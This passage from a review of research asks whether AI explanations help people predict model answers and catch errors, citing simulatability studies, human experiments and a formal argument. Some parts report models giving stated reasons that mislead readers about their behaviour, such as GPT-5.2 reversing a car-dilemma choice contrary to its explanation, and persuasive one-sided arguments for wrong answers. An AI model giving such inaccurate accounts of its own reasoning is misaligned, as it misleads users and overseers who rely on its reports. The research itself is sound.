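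In the study by Si and colleagues, self-contradiction was the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting a one-sided explanation, at 40.7%. In one example, the claim was that a man died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The explanation for why this was false placed his death in a Massachusetts town and his burial in a New York cemetery. One participant wrote, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim." People can catch such contradictions without knowing the subject, but this doesn't help them spot a wrong answer supported by a coherent argument. There will also be fewer contradictions to catch as models make fewer slips.

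### What helps people reject a wrong answer?

The best-supported aid is text from outside the model. It helped people reject wrong answers in the experiments by González and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, and in the fact-checking study it did much less harm than the model's own argument. It works only if it bears directly on the answer, people read it closely and it is short enough for the medium. Expressions of doubt also look promising if they match the model's real confidence. Two-sided explanations lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, mainly by making them less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

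Extra length and one-sided arguments mostly make answers more persuasive, but an argument can sometimes also help people with wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. With explanations written by a language model, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right predictions and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only the prediction. Explanations written by experts helped less, with rates of 68.3% and 36.2%.

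This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models' explanations merely persuade. It also differs from Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment on LSAT questions, in which explanations were no better than showing the model's confidence. The kind of question may partly account for the new result. An LSAT question contains the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text, but a reader who doesn't know how many games Joe Torre won has nothing to check an argument against.

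## Do language models' explanations of themselves help predict their next answers?

A language model's reason for one answer may also suggest how it would answer a related question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test free-form written explanations for this, using counterfactual simulation. One of its examples came from GPT-4.

| Step | Example |
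|---|---|
| Question | Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca? |
| Model's answer | Yes |
| Stated reason | Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork, and a BLT contains bacon |
| Changed question | Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? |
| Answer a reader would predict | Yes |
| Model's actual answer | No |

The stated reason is sensible and factually correct, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 will answer the next question.

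Language models wrote changed versions of each original question, and people judged what answer, if any, the model's explanation implied for each version. The researchers then measured two properties of the explanation. Precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers. Generality is the variety of questions the explanation applies to, since one that applies only to near-copies of the original question is little help in predicting other answers. On yes/no trivia, the explanations implied an answer to only about 59% of the changed questions, although the questions were meant to be predictable. Where they did imply an answer, precision was about 80% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

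Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanation. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

The study had no group that made predictions without the explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had said "yes" about the BLT might also have guessed "yes" about the pork belly. Some items depended on facts the explanation left out. In one, the model's explanation stated that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the changed question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

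*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer outputs. A reader can't predict the exact wording of a news summary, but can use an explanation such as "the summary should include the key event" to predict that a summary of a report on the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony. Explanations helped with news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the method suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

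### Eighteen models and five predictors

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* added the missing comparison and tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models chose between two answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon or whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Apart from the car dilemmas, the cases came from existing datasets, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.

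Five language models made the predictions, and no people took part. Each predictor saw the first case, the tested model's answer to it, and the second case, then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case. It did this once without the tested model's explanation of its first answer and once with it.

If a predictor is already right 90% of the time, an explanation can add at most ten percentage points. The researchers therefore divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible, and called the result the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

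NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A_with and A_without are the predictors' average accuracy with and without the explanation. For the model Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%, so

NSG = (0.8144 − 0.7118) / (1 − 0.7118) = 0.1026 / 0.2882 ≈ 0.356.

The explanations removed about 36% of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 1 would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value would mean that they made predictions worse.

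Every model had a positive NSG, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Very small models scored lowest, but above a modest size, larger models did not score higher. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%.

The NSG also varied widely by topic. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from several of the smaller models made the predictors worse. The NSG for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%.

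Part of the gain came from reducing a common error, in which predictors predicted that the tested model's answer would change between the two cases when it stayed the same. As a predictor, Qwen3-32B made this error 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Always predicting that the answer will stay the same would avoid the error entirely, so some of the improvement may not require any understanding of how the tested model decides.

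Better predictors also gained less from the explanations. The two strongest improved by about five points and the other three by 11 or 12. The difference remains when the gains are measured as a share of the predictors' initial errors. By the reported averages, the explanations removed about a third of the weaker predictors' errors and just under a quarter of the stronger ones'.

### How much comes from self-knowledge?

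A model's explanation might help predict its next answers because the model has some access to its own reasons, or just because any sensible explanation of the same answer would help. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the tested model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
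|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In the first of two paired cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited her low pay for her age and education. In the second case, she had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 switched to "will stay" and Sonnet did not. All five predictors got both answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

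A model's own explanation had a statistically significant advantage over other models' explanations in every family, which is good evidence that these explanations contain some information specific to the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes this to privileged self-knowledge. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. Other models' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. Those explanations may help because models from different companies weigh the same features in similar ways, or just because a written argument helps a predictor think about the case.

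### Explanations that misled every predictor

In 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one of the car dilemmas, the car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

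In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It then predicted that a black, divorced woman with the same job and education did not. Its first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the example can't show which of them mattered.

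The overall pattern doesn't support the idea that models hide socially sensitive reasons, though such cases might suggest it. On the income questions, misleading explanations were 1.6 times as common when the person's education changed as when it didn't, while changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference. Models seem to have more trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

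The label "highly misleading" is a little too strong, because it covers every pair that all five predictors got wrong with the explanation, even if they would also have got it wrong without it. Some models give different answers when asked the same question twice. Even a predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answers perfectly would reach an NSG of only 77.8%, so no explanation could have prevented all the errors.

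Readers can't tell from the text which explanations are misleading, so those who rely on explanations that usually help will sometimes be confidently wrong.

### What happened when people made the predictions

Hong and Roth ran a similar test with 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models regularly. The volunteers saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer, predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

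In one item, GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. It explained that Oscars and pins have different shapes and weights, but also that Oscars are awards and that the game would damage them. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. A reader could use the first reason to predict "yes" or the other two to predict "no".

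With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

| Kind of follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Changes a condition, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
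| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

Hong and Roth's study gives no good evidence that explanations improve people's predictions, though they conclude that explanations consistently help both people and language models. With 100 questions of each kind, people's gain of two percentage points is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The margin of error would be about five points if the predictions were independent. The volunteers had also practised the task by the time they saw explanations. A real gain of a few points is still possible, since the study could have missed one that small.

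Confidence rose much more, by over a point on a five-point scale. Unless people were far too cautious at first, the explanations left them overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations make people surer of an answer without making them better at judging it.

The volunteers' comments show how an explanation could help or distract. Some found a general rule in it and applied the rule to the follow-up question. One read a remark about free and reduced-price lunch programmes and inferred that GPT-4 would answer that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school. Others relied on a detail that sounded relevant but didn't determine the answer. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer assumed GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger. When the follow-up question changed an important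 condition, the explanation often didn't address that condition.

### Why the language-model judges gained more

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. On average across all the models being explained, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 31 percentage points from explanations and GPT-4.1 gained about 15.

The comparison with people is unfair, however, because the model judges could decline to guess and people could not. The researchers counted every refusal as a wrong answer. On follow-up questions with changed quantity words, seeing GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 32.9% to 56.3%, mostly because it guessed more often. It guessed on 39.2% of the questions without explanations and 66.1% with them, and its guesses were right 83.9% and 85.3% of the time, respectively.

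The table below averages the results for GPT-4's explanations over all seven kinds of follow-up question. The middle column replaces each refusal with a coin flip.

| Who made the predictions | Reported gain | Gain if refusals become coin flips | Change in accuracy when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 people | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 points | about 9 points | about 3 points |
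| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30 points | about 15 points | about 2 points |

(These are simple averages of the published results, a few of which don't quite add up, so they are only approximate.)

About half of the reported gain disappears if the judges have to guess. The last column probably understates the remaining gain, because explanations led the judges to attempt more questions, and the extra ones may have been harder. But judges forced to guess might do better than a coin flip even without an explanation, which would shrink the gain further. The explanations probably helped the judges, but much less than reported.

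The judges were also poor substitutes for the volunteers. On the questions both groups answered, a judge's prediction matched a volunteer's about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Chen and colleagues found better agreement in 2023, but on a narrower task. They had GPT-4 and people judge whether an explanation logically implied an answer, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.50). On predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, the figures were only 0.30 and 0.27. People agreed so little with each other on this task that matching a typical person did not mean very much.

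### Do language models use the explanations at all?

Poché and colleagues raised a different objection to using language models as stand-ins. They had language models predict the outputs of small text classifiers for tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. The classifiers were wrong on half the test examples, so a stand-in that always gave the true label would score 50%.

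On several datasets, the stand-ins scored above 70% when they saw only a description of the task and the names of the possible labels, without explanations or examples of the classifier's answers. To score 70%, a stand-in must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors, so the stand-ins apparently made many of the same mistakes on their own. On film reviews, they gave the true label nearly every time, whatever else they saw.

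Adding explanations changed few predictions, even when the explanations were very different from each other. For one group of medical professions, one method listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist", while another listed "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for it. The stand-ins averaged 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance.

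One possible remedy is to hide the label names. If "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", a stand-in can't just decide that a biography describes a surgeon and give that answer. But then an explanation can score well by revealing what Class_0 means. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that only gave the real name of each hidden class. It beat every genuine method they tested, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

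This objection applies only partly to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. That study compared the same predictors on the same cases with and without explanations, so a predictor that ignored the explanations and solved the task itself would show no gain. Solving the task correctly would not have helped much in predicting the tested models' answers either, because those models were right only 39% to 67% of the time, averaged over the six datasets with known answers. The study also didn't hide the names of the answers, so the second problem doesn't arise. The stand-ins in Poché's study had at most 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning, so larger predictors might make better use of explanations.

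Nearly all of the gain remained when another model had written the explanation, so predictors may partly be using explanations to reason better about a case, without learning much about the tested model. The size of the gain also depended heavily on the predictor. People may still benefit from explanations, but these two problems make the 11–37% range a poor estimate of how much.

### Step-by-step working and highlighted sentences

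In June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* directly compared self-explanations with the feature attributions that earlier studies had tested, after putting the attributions into words. Three fairly small language models answered questions about a Wikipedia passage. A separate program identified the parts of the passage that had most influenced each answer, and the researchers inserted them into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

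GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without an explanation and then with one. There were 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, by model (points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step working written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
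| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential text, rewritten more fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A plain quotation of the most influential sentence was more useful than the reasons a model gave after answering. Smoother wording didn't help.

The large gain from step-by-step working calls for some caution, because the working can practically give away the model's next answer. In one example, the working noted that the passage didn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question was when that office was founded, and the model answered that the passage didn't say. Working can also help because it is a good analysis of the passage. GPT-5 mini still gained a lot when it used one model's working to predict a different model. Llama 3's working added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3, and an average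 of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models.

Other studies also found no such advantage for step-by-step working. Chen and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of self-explanation, and in Hong and Roth's earlier study, reasons written afterwards did very slightly better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations written for the user were more useful than the Qwen models' private reasoning, which was about five times as long. The ranking in the table may therefore apply only to questions about a passage. It is also based only on language-model judges, and nobody has shown that people would get the same benefit.

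### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary use

Most of these tests use questions with a fixed set of features or a short answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts. A language model picked out an unexpected behaviour, edited the prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

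In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code that picked a random number, and it misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two variables in the prompt from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the mistake to 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the range the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. None of three tools that describe a model's internal activity improved its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. The tested models' own explanations did not improve predictions of these behaviours either, unless the researchers had first trained the models for that purpose.

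This conflicts with the gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, though the two studies chose their cases very differently. A model can name most of the features that might matter in a short patient profile, but the cause of its behaviour in a long conversation may be as incidental as a variable's name. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour for being hard to predict. People who want to foresee failures often face cases like theirs.

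Training may help. Models trained on the results of these experiments became better at predicting how an edit would change their own behaviour, even on prompts from a new source. Training them to write better open-ended explanations had mixed results.

### From the next answer to the next error

Someone can predict a model's next answer without knowing whether it is wrong, as in the hip-fracture case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, predictors given explanations correctly predicted 81% of Gemma 3 27B's answers, but only about half of Gemma's answers were right on the datasets with known correct answers.

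The models' stated confidence didn't fill this gap. Each model rated its confidence in its answer as high, medium or low.

| Stated confidence | Improvement in predictions from the explanation | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57.3% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58.1% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 67.8% |

Explanations were more useful for predicting the model's next answer when the model was confident, but its confident answers were no more likely to be correct. If anything, the few low-confidence answers were correct more often. A user who took a confident answer with an informative explanation as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

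Gemma's coding mistake is closer to what a user needs to know. A user who learns that Gemma relies on variable names can expect it to make mistakes on similar code with suggestive names, because she can work out the correct range herself. None of the self-explanation studies with people tested this kind of failure prediction.

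## Why can people predict a model's output and still miss its errors?

Even if a user learns from an explanation that Gemma relies on variable names, she can't foresee its coding mistakes unless she can work out the correct code herself. Similarly, in HIVE, people with Grad-CAM maps could often tell which label the classifier had chosen, but not whether it was correct.

Chen, Feng and colleagues developed this idea into a proof. As before, f gives the true label and g gives the model's label.

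### What an explanation of the model can reveal

1. An error is a mismatch between f and g, so nobody can find errors by knowing g alone.
2. Most methods compute explanations from g. LIME and counterfactual methods, for example, draw on g's outputs and not on the true labels.
3. An explanation can therefore teach a person about g, but it contains no information about f beyond what g contains. The proof also assumes that the model's answer is already the best guess g can make.
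4. Once a person has seen that answer, the explanation can't tell her any more about the truth or the error unless she knows something about the task.

Chen and colleagues derive this from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. One side represents the world: an arrow runs from the input through g to the model's answer, a line links the input to the true label through f, and arrows run from the model's answer and the true label to the error. The other side represents the person's beliefs about the true label, the model's answer and the error. All three beliefs come from her intuitions about the task, which may be wrong and which here include any relevant knowledge, such as where the prostate is in a scan.

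Without an explanation, the two sides of the diagram share only the input. An explanation adds a path from g to the person, through which information about the model can reach her. By the standard rules for reading such diagrams, the explanation is independent of the true label and the error once the input and g are fixed. What she can learn from it depends on what else she knows.

| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
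|---|---|---|
| She knows the true answer | She can learn to predict the model's answers, and so its errors | She can already see whether the model is wrong |
| She doesn't know the true answer | She can learn to predict the model's answers, but not which are wrong | The explanation tells her nothing more about errors unless she knows something about the task |

The husky experiments belong in the top left cell, and the leaf experiment probably belongs in the bottom left. Doctors and judges who consult a model are usually in the bottom right. There, an explanation can't make the person and the model together more accurate than either alone unless the person has some relevant intuitions.

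Chen and colleagues illustrate the proof with an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanations keep highlighting "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with the label "sports". It can then predict some of the model's answers, but it can't tell when they are wrong because it doesn't know which texts belong in the sports category.

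The proof shows only that explanations can carry information about g, and some carry none. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative only if it narrows down how the model behaves more than the prediction alone does. A tautology fails this test, even if it is perfectly faithful to the model.

### One explanation, two readers

Suppose an app labels a photograph "field mushroom", an edible species, and highlights the white cap and the ring around the stem. Ben and Ana both infer that it will give the same label to the next white mushroom with a ring. Ana also knows that the deadly destroying angel has a white cap and a ring, and that its gills are white, while a field mushroom's are pink or brown. The app didn't highlight the gills, so she looks under the cap, finds white gills and rejects the label.

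Suppose two out of ten such mushrooms are destroying angels. Ben and Ana can both predict all ten of the app's answers, but only Ana can find the two errors. She might have checked the gills anyway, but the explanation gave her a reason to. She can also foresee that the app will get the next destroying angel wrong.

Ana knew which features the app should have used, which Chen and colleagues call an intuition about relevance. People can also have intuitions about mechanism, meaning how a feature should affect the answer. Someone who knows that educated people reoffend less can be suspicious of a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated.

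Chen and colleagues tested how people behave without such intuitions in an experiment with 242 people. Participants used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw a model's answer and which of the two features had supposedly mattered more to it. For 106 participants, the researchers relabelled the features "Feature A" and "Feature B" and disguised their values. These participants agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the 136 who saw the real features.

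The 54% is partly a result of the study's design. The researchers invented the model's answers, and half of those answers contradicted what most people would expect. In the group that saw the real features, 70 people believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more.

| Model's answer | Feature highlighted | How often these 70 people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| What they would expect | Education | 91% |
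| What they would expect | Age | 84% |
| The opposite | Age | 25% |
| The opposite | Education | 22% |

If the model had always given the answer they expected, these people would probably have agreed with it more often than the people who saw disguised features. The experiment therefore doesn't show that knowledge generally makes people more sceptical.

The first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because the model's answers are the same in both. In the second row, the highlight implied that someone had a high income because they were young, or a low income because they were older. This reduced agreement by seven percentage points (p = 0.017). Reversing the answer reduced it by about 60 points or more. Participants mostly compared the model's answer with their own expectations and used the explanation only a little.

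The profiles described invented people with no true incomes, so the study could measure only agreement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't directly test their theorems.

### Testing the assumptions

People's knowledge of the task can be wrong. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a useful sign that a review is fake. Online workers wrote the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. Most readers would dismiss "Chicago" as irrelevant, so they might reject a correct answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that an explanation that highlights such a word could teach people something new about the task, but people would first need a reason to trust the model over their own intuition.

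People can't reliably spot a model's wrong answers by looking for bad reasons, because an answer may be correct even when the model's reason for it is bad. Fok and Weld add that a model can give a wrong answer for a reason that sounds good.

Different explanations also draw on different intuitions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) asked people to think aloud while they used a model's predictions. Participants relied on intuitions about the likely outcome, the features and the AI's limitations. Feature-based explanations increased overreliance, while example-based ones led to better decisions.

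The proof's claim about errors seems too strong. It treats the whole function g as given, but someone who has seen one answer knows very little about g. A model's confidence comes from g alone, and Steyvers and colleagues found that it separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than chance. Even the alien could use that confidence to guess which answers were most likely to be wrong, if it knew that low confidence tends to go with error. This wouldn't improve the alien's final answers on a task with two labels, because the model's label is still the better choice whenever its true chance of being right is above 50%. The proof therefore holds up better for final answers than for knowledge of errors.

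Some explanations use data from outside g, so the proof doesn't apply to them. For example, an explanation may show a similar past case with its true label, and a search system can quote Wikipedia. The error maps in Ray's study came from a network trained on the model's failures. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information, for example by telling people that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature.

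Finally, the proof concerns what a perfectly rational person could learn. An explanation can still help someone with limited attention, such as the tired radiologist. Guo and colleagues describe someone who takes in only a blurred version of the evidence. An explanation might give her some of the detail she missed with less effort than studying the evidence again.

They also reanalysed two earlier experiments to see how much people had to gain. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME heat maps raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, showing them similar reviews by eight, and random highlights by seven. People were poor at this task on their own, so they had plenty of room to improve. But the gain from random highlights suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with the content of the explanations.

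In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no explanation changed their accuracy by more than about two points. Guo and colleagues calculate that nearly all of these explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected.

### When checking is easier than solving

Chen and colleagues show that people need some knowledge of the task, but they don't show how much. On Fok and Weld's account, a person needs enough to check the answer, which may be far less than she would need to work it out herself. To check a path through a maze, for example, she only has to know that it can't cross a wall.

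They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. With 20 points there are about 3.5 billion possible colourings, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

The same kind of explanation can make one answer easy to check but barely help with another. Suppose a system gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that states it. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. But if a system labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

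A small change to the question can also affect whether an explanation helps. Suppose a maze has three exits and a person must find the closest. Fok and Weld predict that showing the path to one exit won't help much, because the person can't tell whether another exit is closer. Showing the shortest path to each exit should help, because the person can compare them. They also expect that an explanation showing only 90% of a path could still save enough effort to be useful. They didn't test these predictions.

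Their main evidence is a table of 29 tests from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations made answers checkable in five of these tests, and in all five, people and the model together outperformed both alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced this result. The pattern fits their account well, but they classified the explanations themselves, using studies whose results were already public. (A later section looks at the evidence on such teams.)

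### Experiments on the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do better when an AI's answers are easier to check. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path. When the AI was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

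The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They varied the effort by using mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares, and by either highlighting the path on the maze or writing it out as directions, such as "left, up, right, up". They varied the benefit by paying 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, checking its answer is worth at most 10 cents on average at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

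The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance, meaning how often people accepted a wrong answer. The estimates are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. If an interval includes zero, the data don't clearly show an effect.

| Comparison | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of answer only, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
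| Highlighted path instead of answer only, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path instead of answer only, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted instead of written path, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted instead of written path, hard mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent per maze, hard mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The results mostly fit the theory. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance and raised accuracy on hard mazes, which take the most effort to solve unaided. On easy mazes they made no clear difference. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in overreliance on medium mazes but found no clear evidence of one. Written paths were no better than the answer alone at any difficulty, although they contained the same information as the highlighted ones. This supports the idea that the effort of using information matters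 as well as its content.

In another experiment, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

The strongest result came from a display that turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw it accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. However, a system that can mark the exact point where its path becomes illegal has already detected its own error. Like Ray's error maps, this display depends on a warning that most real systems can't produce so reliably.

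Ordinary highlighted paths had an unusual advantage too, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. The studies of written questions showed that a language model can support a wrong answer with an argument that has no obvious flaw. The maze experiments tested whether people could detect the AI's errors, so they don't show whether people learned which mazes it would get wrong.

### Do explanations work only where nobody needs them?

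Jessica Hullman, who later worked with Guo on the papers discussed here, wrote a 2023 blog post about a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg. In it, Hullman argued that methods for explaining models come with useful guarantees only in simple cases where people hardly need an explanation.

Her example is SHAP, a popular feature attribution method that divides a prediction among the input's features. If a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, SHAP can recover those contributions exactly, but people can already understand such a model by looking at it. In a more complex model, the effect of one feature depends on others, so a faithful explanation also needs terms for combinations of features. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A short list of scores averages over all these combinations, and the average may not mean much.

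This objection is about whether an explanation describes g well. A similar one applies to checking answers, because someone who knows enough to check the model's answer might not need the model. The earlier experiments give this some support, since explanations of image classifiers helped least with unfamiliar subjects such as dog breeds.

The best reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Highlighted paths clearly helped on the hard mazes, where people most needed help. Someone who has no idea how many seasons *Marco Polo* had can confirm the number by reading one sentence. In such cases, an explanation is useful because the person couldn't easily have found the answer herself.

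But the reply covers only some tasks. Nothing in a defendant's file can prove that she will reoffend, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Fok and Weld accept that most of the tasks researchers study, including medical ones, don't allow easy checking, so the objection still applies to those tasks.

Guo and colleagues, including Hullman, also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help decisions only by making answers checkable. They argue that even a statement of the model's average accuracy could help, if learning that the model is unreliable led a doctor to rely more on what she had seen for herself. This seems right, so checkability is only one way an explanation can help, though perhaps the most dependable one for a single decision.

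### Information that people don't already use

An explanation can be accurate and easy to check and still repeat what a person already knows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose a way to measure what it adds. Let R(D) be the best average score that an ideal reasoner could get from seeing only a person's decisions D, and let R(D, V) be the best score from seeing both D and some further information V. The value that V adds is

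R(D, V) − R(D).

If the person has already made full use of V, this difference is zero, no matter how useful V is on its own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise argues that when an AI advises a person, the joint value of their information is usually what matters. Better scores on a standard benchmark show only that the AI's own information has improved.

Guo, Wu and colleagues tested their measure with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house, such as the year of remodelling, so people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were almost the same (14.3% and 14.5%), but by the researchers' measure, the first AI had about twice as much to add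 to people's own estimates.

Some participants also saw ordinary SHAP scores. Others saw SHAP scores with highlights on the facts that gave the AI information missing from people's own estimates. The researchers made the highlights using true prices and other people's earlier estimates, so this explanation drew on much more than g.

| AI and display | Reduction in people's average error (percentage points) |
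|---|---|
| AI with more to add, no explanation | 5.96 |
| AI with more to add, SHAP | 5.88 |
| AI with more to add, SHAP and highlights | 6.94 |
| AI with less to add, SHAP and highlights | 5.31 |

Ordinary SHAP scores made no noticeable difference, while the highlights improved people's estimates by about one percentage point. With the other AI, the highlights may have done harm, since people's average improvement across all three displays was 5.96 points. The study measured improvement over people's first guesses, so the highlights may have worked by persuading people to move their estimates closer to those of the better-informed AI. That would be reasonable here, but it wouldn't show that people had learned to recognize when the AI was wrong.

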